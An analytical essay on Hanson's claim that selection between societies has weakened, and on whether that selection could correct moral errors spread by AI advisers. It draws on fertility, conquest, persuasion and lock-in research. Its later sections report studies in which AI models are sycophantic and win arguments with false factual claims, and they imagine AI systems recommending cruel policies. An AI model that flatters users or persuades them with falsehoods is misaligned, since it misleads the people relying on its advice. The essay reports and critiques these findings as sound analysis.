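Practices evolve better when feedback is clear. Someone who wants to catch more fish can see who catches the most for their effort, and can copy their fishing methods without copying their religion. It also helps if people can try things on a small scale. A firm can test a new way of scheduling deliveries, and if the test fails, it loses some money and goes back to the old way. Hanson thinks this is why technology and business practice still evolve well, with record rates of innovation.

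Individuals usually can't test deep social norms alone, and the effects of changing them are slow to appear. Suppose everyone would be better off if people finished their education at eighteen and started families at twenty. One couple couldn't test this alone, because employers would still ask for degrees and their friends would still be single. A whole society would have to change, and the results might take fifty years to appear. Selection would then have to act on whole cultures, which requires many well-separated cultures, with new ones forming and old ones dying out.

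Even without selection, people could keep living by norms that had worked well, provided those norms stayed the same and still suited the circumstances. Hanson thinks norms now change too fast for that. Even then, the changes would mostly be sensible if people made them for good reasons. Hanson doubts that people do, because humans learned by copying before they could reason well, and because people commonly use reason to justify decisions they have already made.

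Hanson probably gives reason too little credit. The people who campaigned against the slave trade and footbinding didn't have to wait for a society to fail. Hanson argues in *More Fatal Conceits* that the usual kinds of rational analysis have not been good enough to change morals while keeping them adaptive. But the campaigners wanted to end a wrong, and whether ending it would help their country compete is a separate question.

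### Falling birth rates

Hanson worries about maladaptive norms, which need not be immoral. His main example is the worldwide fall in fertility. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* (2026), he calls it the clearest case of a maladaptive trend, because healthy species don't decline in times of plenty, peace and health. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, and South Korea had about 0.75 in 2024.

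Most people value several of the possible causes Hanson lists, such as contraception, long education, pensions and personal freedom. A norm that lets women decide how many children to have may lower the birth rate without wronging anybody.

A government can also raise births by wronging many people. In 1966 Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, banned abortion for most women and made contraceptives very hard to get. Births per woman rose from 1.9 to 3.7 within a year, then fell as people found ways around the ban. An estimated 10,000 women died, mostly after illegal abortions, before the policy ended with the regime in 1989.

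Hanson considers two explanations for low fertility. Habits that used to lead to more children may now misfire, as when the pursuit of status keeps people studying through their twenties. Selection may also have become too weak to correct such mistakes promptly. Hanson asked five AI language models how much slower correction has become. Their median answer was about 5.5 times slower, so a mistake that once took 50 years to correct would now take 275. This is very weak evidence, because nobody has measured how fast past societies corrected such mistakes, and the question assumed they did so faster.

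Other explanations for falling birth rates don't require selection to have weakened. One reader of Hanson's 2024 post replied that the causes are mainly economic, since women can earn more than they used to, children add less to a household's income, and fewer of them die young. The reader added that Japan did not reduce its birth rate just to copy the West.

*The infertility epidemic* (2025), a post on a blog about how ideas spread, attributes low fertility to ideas that compete with children for people's time and energy. An idea spreads well if its holders become teachers, preachers or influencers, and people who devote themselves to spreading ideas may have fewer children. If that is right, selection on ideas is as strong as ever, but it favours ideas that win followers, whether or not they help a society last.

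An article on Mises Wire objects that Hanson leaves out couples' own ideas about the value of children. But a society can shrink even when couples have excellent reasons for wanting small families.

Hanson thinks differences in fertility are now the main form of selection between cultures, because groups with more children become a larger share of the population even when nobody starves or goes to war. He writes that the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) have been doubling every twenty years. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America. If they kept up that pace while the rest of the world stayed at 8 billion people, they would equal everyone else in about 285 years. It would take that long only because they start from such a small number. Their growth rate corresponds to an s of nearly 0.9 per generation in the formula for a norm's decline, far more than the New Guinea wars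 could have produced. Over three centuries, however, their birth rate could fall or more of their children could leave.

Selection through birth rates also spreads hitchhiking norms. The Amish refuse to fight in wars, as the celibate Shakers did, but they also end most children's schooling at about fourteen and allow only men to be ministers. The difference in births explains much of why the Amish have grown while the Shakers have almost died out, and it would have had the same effect whichever group had the better moral norms.

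*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish do replace modern liberal societies, selection will have worked as it is supposed to. It adds that Hanson's reasons for regretting that outcome, such as the loss of liberal values and several centuries with little innovation, come from the culture that would be dying out. This is a good objection. People who care about liberty do have a reason to worry about low birth rates, but their reason is that liberty is worth keeping, whether or not it is adaptive.

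The loss of innovation is also uncertain. In an interview quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Robert Boyd says that scientific and engineering progress now depends less on population size, because specialised institutions produce it.

### The near end of conquest

The survival of states since 1945 supports Hanson's claim that peace has weakened selection. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied how states have lost their independence since 1816 and found that they rarely lost it by force after 1945. She attributes this largely to an international norm against conquest, which the United States supported. The exceptions include North Vietnam's conquest of South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990, which a coalition of other countries reversed within a year.

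Smaller conquests have been more persistent. Dan Altman found in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) that attempts to seize part of a country remained much more common than earlier researchers had thought. After Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Fazal warned in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that the norm against conquest could weaken.

Because states now end less often, selection among them takes much longer. Even if a single bad norm had ended all the empires that Arbesman studied, the norm would have taken nearly a thousand years to become rare. If only 1 per cent of states ended in each generation, instead of about 11 per cent, this would take about 11,000 years.

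The norm against conquest also protects bad governments. Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg argued in *Why Africa's Weak States Persist* (1982) that some African states survived without controlling their territory because other countries kept recognising them. In an earlier century a stronger power might have taken them over, but their people might not have benefited. King Leopold II of Belgium took over the Congo in the 1880s, and his rule led to the deaths of millions.

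### How different societies still are

It is harder to check whether the world now has a single elite culture. The number of states has grown, with United Nations membership rising from 51 in 1945 to 193 today. But John Meyer and colleagues argued in *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997) that new states adopt much the same institutions whatever their circumstances. They suggested that a newly discovered island society would soon have ministries, economic statistics and citizens with standard rights.

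Other research finds that old differences persist. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, argue that when people moved or their way of life changed, their inherited customs no longer suited their circumstances. Adaptation, borrowing and selection then altered those customs differently in different places. The evidence comes from folklore, music, pictures of common concepts, and the range of people's norms, values and attitudes. Societies with more diverse prehistoric ancestors are more culturally diverse, even though a common environment and shared norms make their members more alike. The same economists' *Roots of Cultural Diversity* (2024) reports that diversity is lower in societies whose ancestors migrated farther from Africa.

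These findings are evidence against the idea that modern life has erased inherited differences. But they are compatible with most of what Hanson says, because some societies can remain more diverse than others while all of them lose variety. Selection between societies also needs differences in the rules that whole societies enforce, and people can tell different folk tales and hold different opinions while living under the same rules about marriage, school and work.

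Surveys provide more direct evidence of change over time. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared answers to the World Values Survey from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Values diverged, especially on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest. This is hard to reconcile with a single world culture. Hanson could reply that he is describing elites, while the survey covers the general public, or that a few blocs of similar countries are a poor substitute for hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures.

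### Selection that kills nobody

People can still abandon a society or copy a better one, which may be why Richerson and his co-authors consider selection between groups an important force even now. For example, about 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. In 1989 people began leaving again through Hungary while others protested at home, and a year later the state no longer existed. Its system of one-party rule and central planning had lasted only 41 years and ended without an invasion.

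East Germans, though, had a country with a different system to go to, and they could see on West German television how people lived there. If both countries had had the same system, East Germans would have learned nothing from comparing them.

Imitation can also leave the worst norms in place. China's leaders began introducing markets in 1978, partly because they had seen Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore grow rich. But they kept one-party rule because they had no wish to copy anything that would limit their own power, and in 1989 the army killed at least hundreds of protesters in Beijing.

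Small cultures still vanish. Nearly half of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are endangered, and *Global predictors of language endangerment* (Bromham et al., 2022) estimates that about 1,500 could disappear by the end of the century. So Hanson exaggerates when he says that cultures hardly ever die. But the study found more endangerment where there were more roads and more years of schooling, which suggests that languages disappear because their speakers join a larger society, regardless of how good their old norms were. Few new cultures form in isolation, so these losses also reduce the variety that selection needs.

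The decline of war and famine is a moral gain, even if it has weakened selection on norms. Alex de Waal estimated in *Mass Starvation* (2018) that great famines have killed more than 100 million people since 1870, the great majority of them before 1980. Bringing such disasters back to strengthen selection would do enormous immediate harm, and selection often spreads cruel norms along with good ones.

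Hanson himself says that reviving poverty, war and disease would do severe harm. In *Directed Culture Trials* (2026), he warns that civilisations may go on rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. Deliberate trials of new norms might be one way, but the people running them would have to decide what counts as success, and if they counted births, they would have judged Ceaușescu's abortion ban a success in its first year.

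## Whether selection could correct a moral error endorsed by AI

An AI-endorsed conclusion is a moral or philosophical claim that people accept and act on mainly because AI systems recommend it. If such a claim is wrong and nobody argues against it, only competition between societies could correct it, and Hanson thinks this competition is already too weak to keep modern norms in check. Even strong competition would correct only some mistakes, depending on how they affect the societies that make them.

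### Three mistaken conclusions

Suppose AI advisers tell officials that loyalty comes first, so a judge is right to rule for a friend against a stranger. Courts become unreliable, investors take their money elsewhere, and able people without connections emigrate. Countries that follow this advice fall behind those that don't, and some abandon it to catch up.

Now suppose AI systems recommend that nursing homes keep people with advanced dementia sedated in bed, on the grounds that these patients no longer have any interests that matter. The drugs cost about as much as the homes save on staff. The victims can't complain or leave, and nobody was relying on their work. A country that treats them this way stays as rich and as well defended as before, so selection between societies has no effect on the practice.

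A moral error can also benefit the society that makes it. Suppose AI systems recommend testing new drugs on prisoners without their consent, because the cures will save more people than the tests kill. Most readers will think this is wrong, and we assume here that they are right. A country that does it gets new medicines years before its rivals and exports them. Other governments notice and copy the practice.

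The formula for a norm's decline gives very different results for these three mistakes. Suppose half of all societies start out with each one, and s, the norm's disadvantage per generation, is 0.2 for favouring friends, zero for sedating dementia patients and −0.2 (an advantage) for testing drugs on prisoners. After a century, 31 per cent of societies favour friends, 50 per cent sedate dementia patients and 69 per cent test drugs on prisoners. After five centuries, the figures are about 2, 50 and 98 per cent.

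Favouring friends declines because it puts those who do it at a disadvantage, and a correct moral conclusion that was equally disadvantageous would decline just as fast. If AI systems convinced a country to give a tenth of its income to poorer countries, and they were right, its rivals might outgrow it. Meanwhile, people in the country that tests drugs on prisoners would see exports rise and lives lengthen, and could easily take this as evidence that the advice was good.

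### Correction within ten years

Five centuries is a long time to wait to correct a mistake that may have spread in a few years. Suppose competition must reduce the share of societies holding a mistaken conclusion from nine in ten to one in ten within ten years. As in the slower declines, the odds that a given society holds it must fall by a factor of 81. That requires the odds to fall by a factor of about 1.55 (the tenth root of 81) each year, or about 36 per cent.

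If societies dropped the conclusion only by failing, and those without it never failed, 36 per cent of the societies that held it would have to fail every year. With today's 193 United Nations members, that means about 62 countries in the first year. Even the New Guinea people whose clans disappeared fastest took a generation to lose 31 per cent of them.

Copying could be much faster. A government might stop favouring friends within ten years if it saw a neighbour with honest courts growing richer. But this works only if the neighbour did not take the same advice and the error soon makes the country visibly worse off, and it would not help the dementia patients.

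A conclusion can also spread this fast. It goes from 10 to 90 per cent of societies in ten years if the ratio of societies that hold it to those that don't grows by 55 per cent a year. Whether AI advice could spread a moral conclusion that fast depends on how many people hear the advice and how many of them follow it.

### How far people follow AI advice

The advice could already reach a very large number of people. CTV News reported OpenAI's announcement that it had more than a billion active users, less than four years after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI also claimed in 2026 that people spend four times as much time on ChatGPT as on all other AI apps combined. These are the company's own figures, and they include people who only want help with practical tasks such as spreadsheets.

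*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It examines cases where people handed a personal judgement or decision, such as whether a relationship was right for them, to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In 68,000 prompts from public records, such cases became more common between 2023 and 2026, and younger users did this more than older ones. Fifty-two volunteers also donated 140,000 prompts from their own histories for analysis. Many had not realised how often they used AI in this way, and were unhappy when they found out.

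People often like the advice AI gives them. A British poll covered in Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* found that more than half of the adults who had asked AI for personal or relationship advice considered it more helpful than their friends or family. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants at first preferred the AI's advice in 27 per cent of ethical dilemmas. They preferred it in 47 per cent after seeing how good it was, and in 53.7 per cent when they didn't know which advice came from the AI. Their remaining reluctance therefore seems to come partly from knowing that the advice is from an AI.

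People can like advice without being changed by it, but *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found that language models given a moral leaning shifted the moral inclinations of people who talked to them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a person, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who chose the topics and had prepared for them, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who were initially opposed, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

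The AI systems won mainly by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers made an AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. This suggests that a bad argument for a moral norm could spread almost as easily as a good one if it came with enough factual claims.

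But most of the AI systems' effect faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. In another of the experiments, talking to an AI increased charitable giving by over three times as much as talking to a professional fundraiser, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on generosity.

Other results also suggest caution. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a decision about helping others before making it, and the stakes were real. They preferred the AI's advice to another participant's, but neither changed what they did. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) cites earlier research in which people gave other people's advice only about 20 to 30 per cent of the weight in their judgements.

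One conversation with an AI probably won't change a country's moral norms. Asking the same system for advice every week for ten years could have a different effect, but no experiment has lasted long enough to show this.

### When many societies consult the same models

Selection can correct a moral mistake only if some societies accept it and others don't. Suppose there are 100 societies, and each has a 20 per cent chance of accepting some moral mistake. If they decide independently, about 20 accept it and the other 80 provide a comparison. If they all follow the advice of one AI model, which has the same 20 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 20 per cent chance that all 100 accept the mistake. The average number of mistaken societies is 20 either way. But when all 100 are wrong, there is no neighbour without the mistake to copy, and no rival that can benefit from having avoided it.

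Using several models reduces the danger if their errors are independent. With three such models, the chance that all of them are wrong falls to 0.8 per cent. But their errors are probably related, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. What users wrote about Sydney online became training data, and people could later get similar behaviour from other companies' models with a few lines of prompting.

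AI could also make people's opinions more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes an experiment in which people wrote about a topic with help from a biased model, and their answers to a later survey moved towards the model's bias. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a network in which an AI system slightly alters people's messages. The direction of the system's bias influences where the group's opinion settles, even though nobody asked the AI for its view.

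This could lead to lock-in, a state in which a norm or value has become very hard to change, whether it is right or wrong. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how this might happen. In the model, one AI system and many users try to estimate the same unknown quantity, and each user keeps collecting evidence. The AI learns the users' opinions, combines them and reports the result to everyone. The users treat this report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice and become more confident. The AI then learns these more confident opinions, and the cycle repeats.

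What happens next depends on this product:

number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI

Trust of 1 means considering someone else's opinion as reliable as one's own. The product is the factor by which an old opinion gains or loses weight each time it travels from the users to the AI and back. If the product is 0.5, an old observation counts 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which never exceeds 2, so new evidence eventually corrects the group. If it is 2, the same observation counts 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 and so on, and soon outweighs anything new. Qiu and colleagues proved that the group has no chance of settling on the truth whenever the product is above 1. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when trust in each direction is only slightly more than 0.1.

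That threshold looks alarmingly low, but the researchers note that people trust an opinion less when it comes from a larger group. The model also leaves out fact-checking, conversations between users and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users. On the other hand, the users in the model keep receiving good evidence about the answer, which people with a moral question often lack. People in a country that sedates its dementia patients, for example, may receive no further evidence that this is wrong.

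The team also simulated the process with 100 artificial people who repeatedly consulted an authority. A small OpenAI model played both the people and the authority. The people's opinions on four political and social topics converged and ended near one extreme or the other. But this is weak evidence about real people. According to *More Is Not More* (2026), language models tend to seek consensus when they talk to each other, so a group of them may be much easier to lead than a group of people.

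Qiu and colleagues' real-world data are more mixed. They examined 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year, and measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the older GPT-3.5. It also turned downward after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers don't know what caused the drops. People may also bring up a narrower range of topics without agreeing more about them.

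### Institutions that need fewer people

Some moral mistakes make societies less competitive because societies have needed the people they mistreat. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as a guardrail, though far from perfect.

They worry that AI could remove the guardrail even if every AI system does what its owners ask. Firms that replace workers with cheaper machines will outcompete firms that don't, and governments that automate their armies and offices may gain an advantage over those that refuse. Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it. Eventually the economy could grow quickly by the usual measures while most of its activity has little to do with what people need.

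Kulveit and colleagues report that workers' pay has made up around 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century. Suppose human work produces that share of a country's income, and a norm treats a tenth of the population so badly that they produce half as much as they otherwise would. The norm then costs the country 3 per cent of its income, a disadvantage that a rival without the norm could exploit. If human work produced only 5 per cent of the country's income, the norm would cost it 0.25 per cent. Selection would then hardly affect the norm, although the victims would suffer just as much.

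AI could also weaken the pressure that discontented people put on governments. Strikes and desertion work because somebody needs the strikers and the soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to a rentier state, which depends less on its taxpayers because it has other income, such as oil revenue. Automated police would never refuse an order to fire on a crowd. In Railton's account, the authorities make concessions when they can no longer withstand people's discontent, and with enough machines they might always be able to withstand it.

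AI could also speed up the spread of harmful ideas. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI systems might generate and test many versions of an ideology and keep those that spread best, leaving people less time to learn how to resist them. This would be faster cultural evolution, but the version that spreads best need not be good for the society that adopts it.

The argument describes a real possibility, but some of its steps are uncertain. Norway has a large oil income and still serves its citizens well, probably because it was a democracy long before it found the oil. Institutions that people build while they still have bargaining power may therefore outlast that power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the argument for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls while firms still need many human workers, much of the old pressure will remain.

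Needing people has also never guaranteed that a society treats them well, as the planters who depended on slave labour show. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether institutions give people what they want, and explicitly do not claim that today's institutions are just. The safeguard they fear losing protected people who could withhold something valuable, and it never did much for people with dementia.

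### Making lock-in last

A moral mistake that doesn't put a society at a disadvantage can still fade, because rulers die, successors have their own ideas and each generation reads the founding texts differently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do more or less any intellectual work a human can, could remove these causes of change.

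With such systems, a government could store a detailed description of its values, or even a complete AI system that holds them, in many separate places, and compare the copies to find and repair any damage. AI officials would not grow old. If one official's values seemed to have shifted, others could check it against the stored original and replace it with a fresh copy. Finnveden and his co-authors thought that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By comparison, the empires that Arbesman studied lasted about 220 years on average.

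The claim is that this would be technically possible, not that anyone will do it. It depends on AI systems that reliably hold the values their makers intend, which developers can't yet guarantee. A good norm, such as a ban on torture, could last for a million years just as a mistake could. But no rival could replace such an institution, so selection between societies could never correct its mistakes. They would remain unless the institution's founders had left some way to revise its values.

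### New models and rival models

Companies replace AI models far more often than societies replace each other, which is a good reason to be less worried. In the year of conversations that Qiu and colleagues studied, the available versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each changed twice. Within days, a new version can change the advice that hundreds of millions of people get. Gwern's doubts about whether firms and cultures copy themselves faithfully don't apply to software, because people can copy a program exactly.

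Selection among AI models can be fast and precise, but it may favour the models that sell best. Myra Cheng and other researchers at Stanford tested 11 models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports that the models sided with users 49 per cent more often than humans did. In experiments with more than 2,400 people, participants trusted the flattering models more and became less willing to apologise to people they had quarrelled with. Futurism's *Leading AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT and Claude Remain Incredibly Sycophantic* quotes the researchers as saying that the "very feature that causes harm also drives engagement". A company that replaced its model with a more honest one might therefore lose customers.

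Companies also choose models by test scores, and noise in the scores can mislead them. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses what happens when a developer repeatedly adopts whichever candidate scores best. Suppose every new candidate is 1 point worse than the current model, but noise typically shifts the measured difference by 2 points. Each candidate then has about a 31 per cent chance of looking better than the current model. If the developer tries ten, there is about a 97 per cent chance that at least one will look better. The developer then adopts a worse model and reports an improvement. After ten rounds, the model will have lost nearly 10 points, while the developer will have reported a gain almost every time.

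More test questions would reduce the noise, but a moral test also needs an answer key. If the answers come from prevailing opinion, a model will lose marks for being right about something that most people get wrong. A test written that way in 1700 would have penalised any model that condemned slavery.

Models' moral advice changes between versions but does not necessarily improve. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* examined how the system's ethical orientation changed between two versions. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites research showing that more recent versions give rather utilitarian answers, which are based on the total good an act produces, and adds that users and developers may be unaware of this. In an extreme case, such reasoning could support the recommendation to test drugs on prisoners. Neither sales nor test scores can settle whether the trend is an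 improvement, because that depends on an old philosophical dispute.

Critics can also convince a developer that its model's advice is wrong, leading the developer to change the model. This may be the best protection available, since one correction would reach every user. But it is deliberate reform rather than selection, and it works only if someone notices the mistake and the developer is willing to listen.

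Rival models offer a different kind of protection, because someone who consults several may find an objection that a single model would have left out. Discussions between AI systems can also add variety, and *More Is Not More* found that different ways of arranging them produced largely non-overlapping sets of opinions. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) proposes, based on simulations, that AI sways collective opinion more in groups of like-minded people than in mixed ones. A society that preserves disagreement among its members may therefore be harder for any model to mislead.

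But rival models can give different answers about politics and still share a weakness. The 11 sycophantic models included products of rival American companies and of China's DeepSeek. When models give different answers, users may choose the one whose answers match their views, and governments may choose one that supports their policies. Asking for more opinions doesn't always help either. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an app called Moot, in which five AI personas vote on a user's decisions. If the same model plays all five, they could all make the same mistake.

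Competition between models therefore preserves some variety of moral views but does not reliably favour the correct one. This variety is still useful, because people can return to a correct view more easily if somebody still defends it.

### Faster comparisons and simulated societies

AI could also help people learn from the differences between societies before any of them fails. Court records, school results and medical files from thousands of towns contain more evidence than any human team has time to read. AI systems could find towns that differ in one rule but are otherwise similar, and estimate the rule's effects.

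A norm's harm is much easier to detect when there are more places to compare. If a norm raises the risk of failure in a century from 8 to 12 per cent, and 100 societies hold it while 100 don't, then in roughly one century in five the societies with the norm will, by luck, fail no more often than the others. With 1,000 comparable towns on each side, the expected numbers of failures are 120 and 80, and this would happen only about once in 700 centuries. Yearly figures on health or income could reveal some effects even sooner.

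This could make selection by imitation much faster for mistakes like favouring friends. But AI can't make children grow up faster, so the results of a new way of raising them would still take decades to appear. The towns must also differ. If they all took their rules from the same AI system, there would be little to compare.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a good result. A comparison based on income will favour the drug tests and leave out the harm to the dementia patients. A comparison based on the well-being of everyone affected, including the patients, could reveal the wrong done to them even though their country is doing well. This is an advantage over competition between societies, which doesn't select against a harm that has no effect on competitive success. But people will include the patients only if they already believe that the patients' interests matter. An AI system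 that has persuaded everyone otherwise would probably leave the patients out.

Simulation seems to avoid the long wait. Researchers could create two societies of artificial people, give each a different norm, and simulate a century of both in an afternoon. They could repeat this thousands of times without the risk of harming a real country.

So far, however, simulated people are poor substitutes for real ones. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that, for many groups and issues, people simulated by language models gave much less varied answers than real people did. Minority views shrank or disappeared. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous public, as in "they say".) This is a serious flaw in a tool for detecting moral mistakes, because the first people to object to an accepted practice are usually a small minority. A simulation of Britain in 1780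 that left out the campaigners against the slave trade might well show the trade continuing unopposed for another century.

Better models may fix this, but another problem arises if the model that gives the mistaken advice also plays the simulated people, because they may all find the advice convincing. The simulated nursing homes would sedate their patients, none of the simulated relatives would object, and the researchers would conclude that the policy had caused no trouble.
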